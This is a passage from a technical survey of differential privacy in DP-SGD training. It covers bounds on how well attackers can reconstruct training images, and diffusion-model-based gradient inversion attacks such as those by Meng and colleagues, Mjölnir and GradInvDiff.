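Preventing reconstruction can take much less noise than hiding whether someone took part. If a developer wants an attacker with a κ of one in a million to succeed at most 1 per cent of the time after 100 rounds, a σ of 4.1 is enough. Limiting the best guess about participation to 54 per cent accuracy over the same 100 rounds takes a σ of about 48. The smaller σ is enough only if κ is right. If the attacker actually has a shortlist of ten candidates, a σ of 4.1 allows a success rate of up to 87 per cent.

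Balle and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction. It concerns exact reconstruction when there are two candidate records, one more likely than the other by a factor of e^ε. If the release never lifts the attacker's success above κ for any such pair, the procedure must be differentially private with that ε and a δ of zero. If the release does lift it above κ, the smaller the gain, the smaller the δ. A developer who wants protection from attackers with arbitrarily good priors therefore needs differential privacy.

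### Attacks without an image prior

Balle and colleagues tested how well an attacker could reconstruct a training image from the finished model alone. They trained thousands of copies of a classifier, each with a different image in place of the target, and trained a second network to map a classifier's weights back to that image. The second network recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained without privacy on MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When the classifiers were trained with noise, it failed even at a large ε. At stronger privacy settings it still produced realistic digits, but they did not match the target.

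Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker much more information: the noisy gradients from all 100 rounds, every other training record and the target's label. They trained a small network with 7,960 weights on 1,000 MNIST digits and the last layer of a large network on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, using every record in every round. The attacker subtracted the known records' gradients from each noisy gradient, then started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels for a million steps to make its clipped gradients match what remained. The attacker knew the image size and the range of pixel values, but nothing about what digits or photographs look like.

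When ε was large, this attack had orders of magnitude less error than the one on the finished model. But it began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The 600 rounds of the running example have an ε of 33.7, which is below both ranges.

The formula for γ makes such large values less surprising. Hayes and colleagues calculated κ for an attacker who considers every combination of pixel values equally likely and must get every pixel right to within about an eighth of the brightness range. They found a κ of about 10⁻⁴⁷² for MNIST and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰ for CIFAR-10. With these priors and a δ of 10⁻⁵, γ reaches one half at an ε of about 1,280 for MNIST and 4,650 for CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured average error, while γ averages over targets drawn from the prior, nearly all of which would look like static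 here. Real digits have dark backgrounds and connected strokes, so an attacker who has seen a few digits starts with a far higher κ.

For simple priors, Balle and colleagues worked out how protection grows with the size of the image. If the attacker knows only that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the share of the ball within distance η of any guess is at most η^d. With δ = 0, the success rate is therefore at most η^d · e^ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so with η = 0.5 this limit stays below 1 until ε reaches 2,129. The calculation doesn't apply to a generative prior, because real photographs occupy a tiny part of the ball.

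### An attack that nearly reaches the limit

If every known attack succeeded far less often than γ allows, the formula might be too cautious. Hayes and colleagues tested this with an attacker who has a shortlist that includes the target. In each round, the attacker subtracts the known gradients from the noisy release, then takes the dot product of the result with each candidate's clipped gradient. The attacker adds up each candidate's scores over all rounds and guesses the one with the highest total.

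The total can identify the true target because it measures how far each release points in the direction of a candidate's gradient. If all gradients have length C, the target's total grows by an average of C² per round, while the total for a candidate whose gradient is at right angles to the target's stays at zero on average. In both cases, each round's noise has a standard deviation of σC². Over 100 rounds, the target's average lead grows 100-fold, but the standard deviation of the total noise grows only tenfold.

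This attack was run 10,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each privacy setting, each time with a shortlist of ten random images. The formula limits the success rate to about 0.16 at an ε of 1, 0.76 at 10 and almost 1 at 100, and the attack came very close to the limit at all three. The model trained at an ε of 10 reached 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 per cent for the best model without privacy. So a useful model trained with a formal guarantee can still let an attacker pick the right photograph from ten about three times in four.

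On the same MNIST models, the shortlist attack also did far better than the attack without a prior, even when Hayes and colleagues helped the attack without a prior by choosing the candidate closest to its reconstruction. In many cases where matching gradients pixel by pixel could not identify the target, the releases still contained enough information to do so.

Further tests on MNIST changed one condition at a time:

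- **Size of the network.** Increasing the number of weights from 7,960 to 796,000 made almost no difference, as expected from a μ that doesn't depend on the number of weights.
- **Kind of image.** Shortlists of random static gave nearly the same results as shortlists of digits. How natural the candidates looked didn't matter, only how many there were and how distinct their gradients were.
- **Length of the shortlist.** With up to 1,024 candidates, the attack stayed fairly close to the limit at an ε below 10. The gap widened for longer lists and larger ε.
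- **Length of the gradients.** With C = 0.1, clipping shortened every gradient to the full C and the attack met the limit. With C = 1, the average gradient length fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as ε rose from 1 to 40, and the attack fell short. The formula assumes that the target's gradient has length C, so it overstates the risk for records with shorter gradients.
- **Knowledge of the other records.** When the attacker did not subtract the other gradients, the attack did slightly worse with 4 other records in the training set. With 128, it did no better than guessing.

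The last test suggests that real attackers, who rarely know every other record, may have a much lower chance of success than γ. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, extended reconstruction robustness to attackers who know only the distribution the records come from, and proved that this is a strictly weaker requirement than protection from an informed adversary. But a developer who relies on the attacker's ignorance needs to know how much the attacker knows, and the attacker may be able to approximate the gradients of similar records easily.

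### Why equal ε can allow different success rates

Hayes and colleagues also trained models with different sampling rates but the same guarantee, an ε of 4 at a δ of 10⁻⁵ over 100 rounds, by adjusting σ to keep ε constant. When each record had a 1 per cent chance of being included in a round, γ for ten candidates was about 0.20 and their attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance, γ was about 0.35 and the attack succeeded about 32 per cent of the time.

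Kaissis and colleagues explain why two procedures with the same ε and δ can have different γ. Each procedure has a curve that gives the best hit rate for every false-alarm rate, and γ is the hit rate on this curve at a false-alarm rate of κ. A single pair of ε and δ doesn't determine the whole curve, so the two curves can differ at κ. In the researchers' calculations, the curves differed noticeably with few rounds but coincided with 10,000, so equal ε then meant equal γ.

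They also replaced the simulation that Hayes and colleagues used for sampled training. That method draws random releases and keeps only the fraction κ that most strongly suggest the target was present. With a million draws and a κ of one in a million, the whole estimate rests on a single draw. For many rounds and a low sampling rate q, Kaissis and colleagues instead use the same Gaussian formula with

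μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For the earlier example with σ = 4, 10,000 rounds and a sampling rate of 1 per cent, μ is about 0.25. An attacker with a shortlist of ten succeeds at most about 15 per cent of the time, and an attacker with a κ of one in a million succeeds at most about 3.4 times in a million. Without sampling, both limits would be nearly 100 per cent. Kaissis and colleagues caution that the approximation isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit unless someone checks its error.

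### One limit for every κ

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that the same argument works for any differentially private procedure and for more kinds of attack. Replacing G with the procedure's own curve gives a limit on how often an attacker can reconstruct a record, infer one attribute such as a diagnosis, or find a description that singles out the target among the candidates.

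Since κ is often unknown, they also consider the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of success with the release minus the chance without it. Its largest value over all κ is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 for Gaussian noise. In the running example, one round can add at most 8 percentage points to any attacker's chance of success, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. This limit rises to 70 points after 100 rounds and 99 after 600.

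Kulynych and colleagues applied this to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with an ε of 10.6 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The limit on an attacker's advantage is more than 99 percentage points with a standard conversion from ε, 73 with the Rényi method and 52 with their own. They also fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews, setting the noise so that no attacker could gain more than 15 points. Their more exact calculation required about 20 per cent less noise than the Rényi one, and accuracy rose from 52 to 70 per cent at the same calculated risk.

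They warn that developers could abuse limits for a particular κ by choosing too low a κ, which makes the calculated risk look smaller than it is. The limit on advantage avoids this problem but can greatly overstate the danger to images that are hard to guess. After 100 rounds, it allows a gain of 70 points, while an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million chance can gain at most 0.36 points.

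### When the attacker knows something about this target

*Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on DP-SGD that succeed more often than the published values of γ allow. These attacks are not a counterexample to the proof, because they use facts about the individual target that the calculation of κ left out.

In the licence plate example, if the attacker knows nothing about the four digits, κ is 1 in 10,000 and γ after 100 rounds is 4.9 per cent. If a witness has told the attacker the first two digits, only 100 combinations remain, so κ is 1 in 100 and γ is 40 per cent. If this attacker succeeds 30 per cent of the time, that exceeds 4.9 per cent but doesn't violate the guarantee, because the limit for an attacker with the clue is 40 per cent. The derivation assumes the attacker has only the release, the other records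 and a prior shared by all targets. If the attacker also has a clue about each target, the prior must be the distribution that remains after the clue, and the same proof then works for each possible clue.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues conclude instead that success rates are a poor measure of risk. In their clearest example, the attacker already has the whole record and hands it back, so the success rate is 100 per cent even if the release is pure noise. They also object that an attacker can learn general facts about people from a model, such as a link between smoking and cancer, and use them to guess facts about someone whose record was never used to train it.

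They propose measuring reconstruction advantage instead. This is the attacker's success rate when the client trained on the target's record, minus the success rate when the client trained on another record from the same prior. The attacker has the same clue about the target in both cases. The attacker who returns a known record succeeds equally often in both, so the advantage is zero.

Their general limit on this advantage holds whatever clue the attacker has. It equals the largest change that replacing one record can make to the probability of any set of releases. For Gaussian noise and gradients clipped to C, the limit is 2Φ(μ) − 1, with μ still calculated for adding a record. In the running example, the limit is 16 percentage points after one round and 96 after 100. A developer who knew only that ε was 1.6 for replacing a record, and not that the noise was Gaussian, would get a limit of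 66 points for one round.

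## How much error every reconstruction must contain

The success bound γ depends on a threshold, so a reconstruction that narrowly misses the threshold counts as a complete failure, even if it reveals most of a face. A second kind of bound sets a minimum on the average error, which also accounts for partial reconstructions.

### Fisher information and unbiased attackers

The earliest of these bounds treat the target's pixels as unknown quantities that the attacker estimates from a noisy measurement. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of the release changes when a pixel changes slightly. For a clipped gradient with Gaussian noise it is the matrix

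JᵀJ / (σC)²,

where J contains the derivatives of the clipped gradient with respect to the pixels. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, used the largest eigenvalue of this kind of matrix, here called λ, to measure how much a model leaks about each training record. By a classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of a pixel has a variance of at least 1/λ. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true value on average over the noise, whatever the true value is.

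Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, extended this to DP-SGD and derived another bound from Rényi differential privacy. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an unbiased attacker's mean squared error per pixel is at least

1 / (4(e^r − 1)),

where r is the Rényi privacy parameter of order 2. In the running example with σ = 4.84, r is 4T/σ² for replacing a record, so the bound is 1.34 after one round and about 10⁻⁸ after 100. Neither figure is much use. An attacker who ignores the release and guesses mid-grey for every pixel never has an error above 0.25, and an error of 10⁻⁸ would be invisible. Hayes and colleagues also found the Rényi bound to be far below the error of their own attacks.

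The Fisher bound falls more slowly as the noise decreases, but it has the same gap in coverage. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones and calculated a Fisher bound above 1 for every training image, which they described as perfect privacy. Bourne and Allison point out that the mid-grey guess has a lower error than that bound without any access to the model. When Guo and colleagues ran a real attack on a model with much less noise, it reconstructed some images more accurately than the bound allows. They attribute this to bias in the attack.

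The earlier calculation with one gradient coordinate shows how much bias can matter. The Cramér–Rao bound gives an unbiased attacker an expected squared error of at least 23.4, which is 95 times the error of the best denoiser. The denoiser can do better than the bound because it pulls its estimate towards the typical value, and the bound covers only unbiased estimates. Any attack that favours plausible images is biased in the same way, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that even a simple smoothness prior is enough to introduce bias. Their general formula allows for bias, but some of its terms depend on the attack, so a developer can't apply it to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

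Fisher information is still useful for ranking records by risk. In the experiment with zeros and ones, the attack reconstructed the images with the highest Fisher information and failed on those with the lowest. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, the photographs that leaked most were ones people also find hard to classify, while typical pictures of their class leaked least.

### Adding the prior to the bound

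The van Trees inequality extends the Cramér–Rao bound to biased attackers by adding the information in the prior to the information in the release. In the one-coordinate example, the prior contributes 1/0.5² = 4 and the release contributes 1/4.84² = 0.043. The expected squared error is therefore at least 1/4.043 = 0.247, which the best denoiser achieves.

*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this inequality to systems in which a user sends a processed version of an image instead of the image itself. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) uses the same kind of bound for gradients. To calculate the bound, the defender needs to know how steeply the prior probability changes around each image. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*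 (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) obtains this slope from public diffusion models, because the noise they predict is proportional to it.

Hwang and colleagues also tightened the bound for encodings that preserve some directions of the image and discard others. Suppose the Fisher information is 99 in one direction and 1 in another, and the prior adds nothing. The older bound averages the information and takes the reciprocal, which gives a minimum error of 1/50 = 0.02. The newer one averages the errors in the two directions, which gives (1/99 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.505.

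In DP-SGD, clipping limits the length of a gradient but not the matrix J, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes, so σ and T alone don't limit the Fisher information. The developer has to measure it during training, which takes considerable computation, and keep the values for individual images secret because they depend on the private data.

### How many bits the releases carry

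Mutual information avoids this obstacle. It measures how much, on average, the releases reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the target, in nats or bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

As in the proof of the success bound, the derivation compares releases with and without the target. For one full-batch round, these are two Gaussians whose centres are ‖v‖ apart, where v is the target's clipped gradient. The average logarithm of their likelihood ratio, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is ‖v‖²/(2σ²C²). Clipping keeps this at or below 1/(2σ²). The mutual information can't exceed the average of this divergence over all possible targets, and the limits for successive rounds add up. T full-batch rounds therefore reveal at most

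R = T/(2σ²) nats,

which is the same as μ²/2. In the running example, R is 0.03 bits after one round, 3.1 bits after 100 and 18.5 bits after 600.

For comparison, an uncompressed colour pixel takes 24 bits to store. But the leaked bits could instead distinguish between whole images. In principle, 3.1 bits are enough to pick one image out of eight, and 18.5 bits are enough for one out of about 365,000.

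When each round uses a random sample of the records, Bourne and Allison compare noise alone with a mixture in which the target's gradient is only sometimes added to the noise. In the earlier example with σ = 4, 10,000 rounds and a sampling rate of 1 per cent, this comparison gives an upper limit on the leak of about 0.05 bits. Without sampling, the limit would be 451 bits. The calculation uses only the noise multipliers and sampling rates, so a developer can do it before training and for any network.

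### From bits to error

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study compression, connects the number of bits to the error. Suppose an image consists of d numbers and its prior has entropy h, a measure of how spread out the plausible images are. Suppose also that a reconstruction has a mean squared error of D per number. Someone who holds the reconstruction is still uncertain about its error, but that uncertainty is at most (d/2) · ln(2πeD) nats, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given mean square. The reconstruction must therefore carry at least h − (d/2) · ln(2πeD) nats about the image. It can't carry more than R, since it is computed from the releases. Solving for D gives

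D ≥ e^(2(h − R)/d) / (2πe).

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, proved a bound of this form for any attack, biased or not. If the d numbers are independent Gaussians with variance v, the bound simplifies to D ≥ v · e^(−2R/d). For the single gradient coordinate after one round, the error must therefore be at least 0.240, just below the best denoiser's error of 0.247.

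Dividing by d makes the result depend heavily on the number of independent directions in which the images can vary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If these were independent Gaussians, the 18.5 bits from 600 rounds could reduce the mean squared error by at most 0.8 per cent. If the images varied in only 20 independent directions, the same 18.5 bits could reduce it by up to 72 per cent.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tested this dependence on linear regression with noise added to the finished weights. They proved that reconstruction fails when the leakage limit in nats is far below the number of directions in which the data vary, and that a simple attack succeeds when the limit is far above that number. They then attacked models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, using only the s directions in which the photographs varied most. The error curves for different s nearly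 coincided when plotted against the leakage limit divided by s. With s = 10, the error eventually stopped falling as the leakage limit rose, because ten directions can't fully describe a photograph. A large number of pixels therefore gives little protection if the attacker knows that plausible images occupy far fewer dimensions.

### Estimating the entropy of real images

Nobody knows the exact entropy of a collection of photographs, so Bourne and Allison calculate a lower bound that holds with 95 per cent confidence.

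The proof first adds Gaussian noise to the images so that the entropy in the formula is defined, which it isn't for whole-number pixel values. The model still trains on the original images, and the attacker never sees the noisy ones. Because the noise is independent of the attacker's error, it adds a known amount to the squared error, and the proof subtracts that amount at the end.

They then place a small Gaussian around each image in a sample and calculate the entropy of the resulting mixture. On average this underestimates the true entropy, which makes the error bound too low. They also subtract a margin for sampling variation. Maeng and colleagues' estimate of the prior has no such margin, and Bourne and Allison note that an attack by Maeng and colleagues sometimes had less error than that group's own bound allowed.

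Whole photographs have too many dimensions for this calculation, so Bourne and Allison rotate the image data and split the result into blocks of at most 32 numbers. The rotation doesn't change squared distances. They apply the inequality to each block as if all R bits were about that block, then average the results.

Finally, they divide by the error of the attacker's best guess without the releases. For squared error, that guess is the average image. The result is a ratio of root-mean-square errors. A ratio of 1 means the releases don't help the attacker, and a bound of 0 means the method can't guarantee that a reconstruction contains any error.

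The sample size limits what this method can guarantee. With n images, the estimated entropy can exceed the entropy of the added noise by at most log₂ n bits, so the error bound is 0 once R reaches log₂ n. For the 44,000 faces that Bourne and Allison used from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, that limit is 15.4 bits. The 600 rounds in the running example leak up to 18.5 bits, so a bound above 0 would require more than 365,000 images.

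### Measuring error in LPIPS features

Squared pixel error is a poor measure of what a generative attack reveals. A blurred average of plausible faces has a lower error than a sharp, realistic face, even if the sharp face looks more like the target. Hwang and colleagues describe the opposite problem with handwritten digits, where an attacker can get a fairly low error by drawing white squiggles on a black background.

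Bourne and Allison therefore also bound the error in LPIPS features. They scale the LPIPS network's representation of each image, a list of 31,872 numbers, so that the squared distance between two images' lists is their LPIPS score. The releases carry no more information about these numbers than about the image, so R stays the same and only the entropy and the prior-only error need recalculating. The resulting bound applies to every image a diffusion model could produce, including sharp ones that match the target's texture but not its exact pixels.

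Bourne and Allison say that, to their knowledge, this is the first lower bound on reconstruction error measured directly by LPIPS. Hwang and colleagues had published an LPIPS bound two months earlier, but it applied to encoded images rather than DP-SGD and was much looser than their own pixel bound.

The ratio slightly understates the difficulty for an attacker who must return an image, because the average of many LPIPS feature lists doesn't correspond to any real image. The best single image Bourne and Allison found without using a release had a ratio of 1.045 on CelebA and 1.131 on MNIST.

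### The guaranteed error at different privacy levels

The table gives their results for CelebA, where the classifier predicts whether the person in the photograph is labelled male. Each training run had 4,400 rounds and used about 2.3 per cent of the records per round.

| ε | Bits leaked, at most | Pixel ratio, at least | LPIPS ratio, at least | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.888 | 0.944 | 92.3% |
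| 4 | 0.58 | 0.805 | 0.892 | 95.4% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.696 | 0.801 | 95.7% |
| 16 | 5.1 | 0.513 | 0.588 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.131 | 0.174 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

At ε = 16, every attack's pixel error must be at least about half that of a guess made without the releases, and the classifier is only one percentage point less accurate than one trained without privacy. Other tasks lose much more accuracy, such as CIFAR-10, where accuracy at the same ε was 70 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without privacy.

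At ε = 8, the pixel ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNette (a set of larger photographs). At ε = 1, most of the gap between the ratio and 1 comes from the method rather than leakage, because the pixel bound reaches only 0.87 to 0.91 even when nothing leaks.

Converting these ratios to decibels allows comparison with published attacks. On CelebA, the average image has a root-mean-square error of 69.3 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or a PSNR of 11.3 dB. Under the bound, no attack can have an average squared error lower than the equivalent of 14.5 dB at ε = 8 or 17.1 dB at ε = 16. A paper that averages the PSNR of individual images can report a somewhat higher figure without contradicting the bound, because a few very accurate reconstructions raise that average disproportionately.

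### How close an attack comes

To test the bound, Bourne and Allison attacked a model designed to leak as much as possible. It has one linear layer and a loss equal to its output, so the gradient is the image minus the average image. The attacker has tens of thousands of other images from the same collection. As in an attack by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker calculates how well each of these images fits the releases, then returns their average, weighted by that fit.

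The table shows the pixel ratios on CelebA, averaged over 100 target photographs. The 100 sampled rounds each used 2 per cent of the records, with the noise set to give the same limit on leakage as the single full-batch round.

| σ for the single round | Bits leaked, at most | Bound | Attack, one full-batch round | Attack, 100 sampled rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.789 | 0.920 | 0.970 |
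| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.628 | 0.884 | 0.941 |
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.373 | 0.768 | 0.840 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.725 |

The average error stayed above the bound in every test, including on MNIST and with LPIPS features. The attack stops improving at a ratio of about 0.7 because it can only blend faces it already has, and none of them is nearly identical to the target. A diffusion model can generate new faces, so this plateau doesn't show how well a generative attack would do at such low noise.

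Of six reconstructed MNIST digits, most were the wrong digit at a pixel ratio of 0.85, and all were right at 0.65. The guaranteed ratio at ε = 8 is 0.754, between these two values, so we can't tell from the guarantee alone whether an attacker could recognise the digit.

To find the source of the gap between bound and attack, Bourne and Allison replaced DP-SGD with a procedure that uses its bits much more efficiently. It finds the image closest to the target in a codebook of 2^R representative images and releases only that image's number. With 8 bits on CelebA, the bound is 0.374 and the best reconstruction from the codebook has a ratio of 0.651. Counting only the information the number gives about each block, instead of all 8 bits, raises the bound to 0.641. Nearly all of this gap therefore comes from counting all 8 bits against every block, and very little comes from the rate-distortion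 inequality.

The attack on DP-SGD had a ratio of 0.768 with the same 8 bits. Noisy gradients spread their information over every direction of the image, including many that contribute little to a good reconstruction. Weaknesses in the attack or an overestimate of the leakage may also explain part of the remaining difference.

### What an average can hide

The bound applies to the error averaged over all images the prior could produce, so an attack can reconstruct some photographs with much less error. In the tests with at most 0.72 bits of leakage, between 9 and 40 per cent of targets had less error than the bound. So little information can't have revealed much about most of them, and many were probably close to the average image. With 8 bits of leakage, at most 3 per cent of targets had less error than the bound.

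The average error alone does not rule out perfect copies of most photographs. A pixel ratio of 0.513 means that 26 per cent of the mean squared error remains, which an attack could achieve by copying 74 per cent of the photographs perfectly and returning the average image for the rest. The success bound γ rules this out when the target is hard to guess. For the CelebA run at ε = 16, the approximate formula for sampled training gives a μ of about 2.8, so an attacker with a κ of one in a million succeeds at most about 3 per cent of the time.

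The proof also assumes that the records are independent. The attacker knows every record except the target, and if one of them is a second photograph of the same person, it reveals something about the target that isn't included in R. Preparing the data can also make records dependent. If a developer subtracts the average of the training images from each one, every processed image depends slightly on all the others. Bourne and Allison recommend calculating such averages from separate data.

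## How generative denoisers reconstruct images from noisy gradients

The limits so far hold for every possible attack. Existing attacks that use generative denoisers differ a lot in design, but they all look for a plausible image whose gradient is close to the noisy one. Bayes' rule determines how much weight each requirement should get.

### Combining the prior with the gradient

Let x be a candidate image, g(x) the clipped gradient it would produce, and y the noisy gradient that the attacker holds. The noise has a standard deviation of s = σC in each coordinate. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y) is proportional to p(x) · p(y | x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

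∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

Each term lists, for every pixel value, how to change it to make the image more probable. Statisticians call such a list a score (unrelated to the scores a classifier gives its classes). *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack on this equation.

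The diffusion model provides the score of the prior, ∇ log p(x). Subtracting the predicted noise from an image moves it towards pictures that were common in training. If a noisy image is √α times a clean image plus √(1 − α) times standard Gaussian noise, its score is the predicted noise divided by −√(1 − α). An attacker who downloads a public diffusion model therefore gets a ready-made prior.

The other term compares the image with the gradient. For Gaussian noise it is

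∇ log p(y | x) = Jᵀ(y − g(x)) / s²,

where J again contains the derivatives of the clipped gradient with respect to the pixels. The difference y − g(x) is the mismatch between the two gradients, and Jᵀ translates it into changes to the pixels. Because of the s² in the denominator, doubling the noise cuts this pull to a quarter, while the pull of the prior stays the same.

In the earlier denoising example, the gradient coordinate follows a bell curve over plausible images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Suppose the attacker observes a value of 1. For a candidate value x, the prior's score is −x/0.5², or −4x, which pulls x towards 0. The observation's score is (1 − x)/s², which pulls x towards 1. The posterior, which is the distribution of x given the observation, is a bell curve centred where the two scores sum to zero.

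| Noise s | Observation's pull at x = 0 | Centre of the posterior | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 4.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

At s = 4.84 the posterior is almost the same bell curve as the prior, so a sampler that draws from it returns a typical value almost unrelated to the target. If the true value is 0.5 for one client and −0.5 for another, their outputs average 0.005 and −0.005 over the noise. A single output typically lies about 0.5 away from either average, so it gives hardly any clue to which client it came from.

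The relative influence of the noisy gradient and the prior can differ across an image's features. If brightening the background changes the gradient a lot but changing the eye colour hardly affects it, the gradient may determine the reconstructed background while the prior determines the eye colour. The reconstructed eyes will still have a definite colour and look as sharp as the rest of the image.

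### Steering an image generator

Meng and colleagues give their attacker the noisy gradient of a single image, the client's model and a public diffusion model trained on photographs of faces. The attack has five steps:

1. Start with an image of pure static.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image hidden in it.
3. Run this estimate through the client's model and compute its gradient.
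4. Take an ordinary denoising step, but tilt it in the direction that brings this gradient closer to the noisy one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no static remains.

The output is a clean-looking image after a single pass through the denoising steps, without any retraining of the diffusion model.

Early in the process, many different clean images could lie under the static. An exact calculation would average the likelihood over all of them, but this would take far too long, so step 2 calculates the likelihood only for their average image. This can give a different result. For example, if an image were a single number, equally likely to be −1 or 1, and its gradient were the square of that number, both possible images would have a gradient of 1, but their average, 0, would have a gradient of 0.

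Meng and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on the error from this shortcut and describe them as limits on the reconstruction error. But an attacker who did the exact calculation would avoid this error and still have only the noisy gradient to work from. Their limits therefore can't replace the ones in the previous section, which apply to any attack.

Meng and colleagues found that when the gradient contains noise, the quality of the intermediate estimates, measured by PSNR against the true photograph, peaks partway through the reconstruction and then declines. They explain that the noisy gradient corresponds to a distorted version of the photograph. As the reconstruction approaches that version, the diffusion model at first produces smoother images that happen to be closer to the original, but eventually it can no longer suppress the distortion.

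The formula for the steering step suggests why. In the exact posterior, the gradient's pull would shrink as the noise grew, but the attack scales the step to a length that doesn't depend on s. A pull that is mostly noise therefore moves the image as far as one that is mostly signal, and the process keeps fitting the noise.

For noisy gradients, Meng and colleagues report reconstruction quality at its peak, which they located by comparing the intermediate estimates with the true image. A real attacker doesn't have that image. They could pick the estimate that looks cleanest, but it may not be the most accurate.

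*Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, compared this fixed-length steering with a version that lets the length vary. With strong noise, the variable-length version produced smooth, realistic faces that shared only broad features with the targets, such as golden hair or glasses. The fixed-length version produced a noisy image in which the target's outline was still faintly visible.

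Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much randomness each sampler uses, but the length of the guidance steps probably matters too. The small convolutional network they attacked has about 134 million weights, while the image has 196,608 values, so no change to the image can reproduce more than a small part of the noise in the gradient. When most of the gradient mismatch is noise, variable-length guidance becomes weak and the prior mostly determines the reconstruction. Fixed-length guidance scales the same weak signal up to full size.

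*GradInvDiff* (Wang, Gan and colleagues) presents a variant for medical images such as chest X-rays and liver scans. In each step, the attacker takes the image that the diffusion model proposes and adjusts its pixels so that its gradient better matches the observed one. The next image is a blend of the proposed and adjusted versions, with the weight of the adjusted version falling steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The gradient therefore shapes the outlines, while the fine detail comes mostly from the diffusion model. This may keep the attack from fitting noise late in the process, but fine detail is often what matters in a scan, and the detail the model adds may be plausible without matching the patient's.

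Ordinary sampling also adds fresh noise at every step. Wang and colleagues keep only the part of this noise along the line between the proposed and the adjusted image. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, this shrinks the random step by a factor of about 100, which makes the process almost deterministic. The remaining noise is as likely to point away from the adjusted image as towards it, so it doesn't push the image towards a better match.

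How well steering works depends heavily on the client's model, even without noise. Meng and colleagues reconstructed faces at 41 dB from the small convolutional network but at only 11 dB from an 18-layer ResNet. They propose predicting reconstruction quality from the size of J, which measures how strongly a network's gradient reacts to changes in the image. This fits the formula, because a small J makes the steering weak. In their results, the measure separates the ResNet from the other five networks but doesn't rank those five correctly. Three of those five are fully connected from the first layer on, so without noise an attacker could get the image by dividing weight gradients by bias gradients and wouldn't need a diffusion model.

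### Denoising before or after the inversion

An attacker can also use a diffusion model to clean the gradient first, then run an ordinary attack on the result. *Mjölnir* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) is based on the observation that adding Gaussian noise to a gradient is the same operation as adding noise to a picture in diffusion training. The attacker intercepts a noisy gradient and builds a surrogate network whose gradients have the same shape. The attacker then runs pictures from FashionMNIST, a public set of small greyscale images of clothing, through the surrogate and records the clean gradients.

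To train a diffusion model on these gradients, the attacker turns each one into a square "image". For example, the attacker adds 24 zeros to the end of a gradient with 1,000 entries and arranges the result in a 32 by 32 grid. The model learns to remove noise from such grids as it would from photographs.

The noisy gradient should enter the denoising process at the step with the matching amount of noise. If the noise has standard deviation M, so that y = g + M · z with z standard Gaussian, dividing by √(1 + M²) gives

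y/√(1 + M²) = √α · g + √(1 − α) · z, with α = 1/(1 + M²).

This has the same form as a partly denoised image in the diffusion process. For M = 1, α is 0.5 and the attacker starts in the middle of the noise scale. For M = 4.84, α is 0.04, so the starting point is almost pure noise. An attacker who doesn't know M has to guess the scaling. The model then removes the noise step by step. The attacker passes the cleaned gradient to an ordinary gradient-matching attack, which returns the image.

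In terms of Bayes' rule, Mjölnir has an easier likelihood than the steering attacks because the observation is the unknown gradient plus noise. The prior is the difficult part, because the shape of a gradient shows how many weights the network has but not their values, and the same picture produces different gradients at different weights. As the noise grows, the output moves towards a typical gradient for a picture of clothing on the surrogate network. The later inversion step can't correct this, since it treats the cleaned gradient as the real one.

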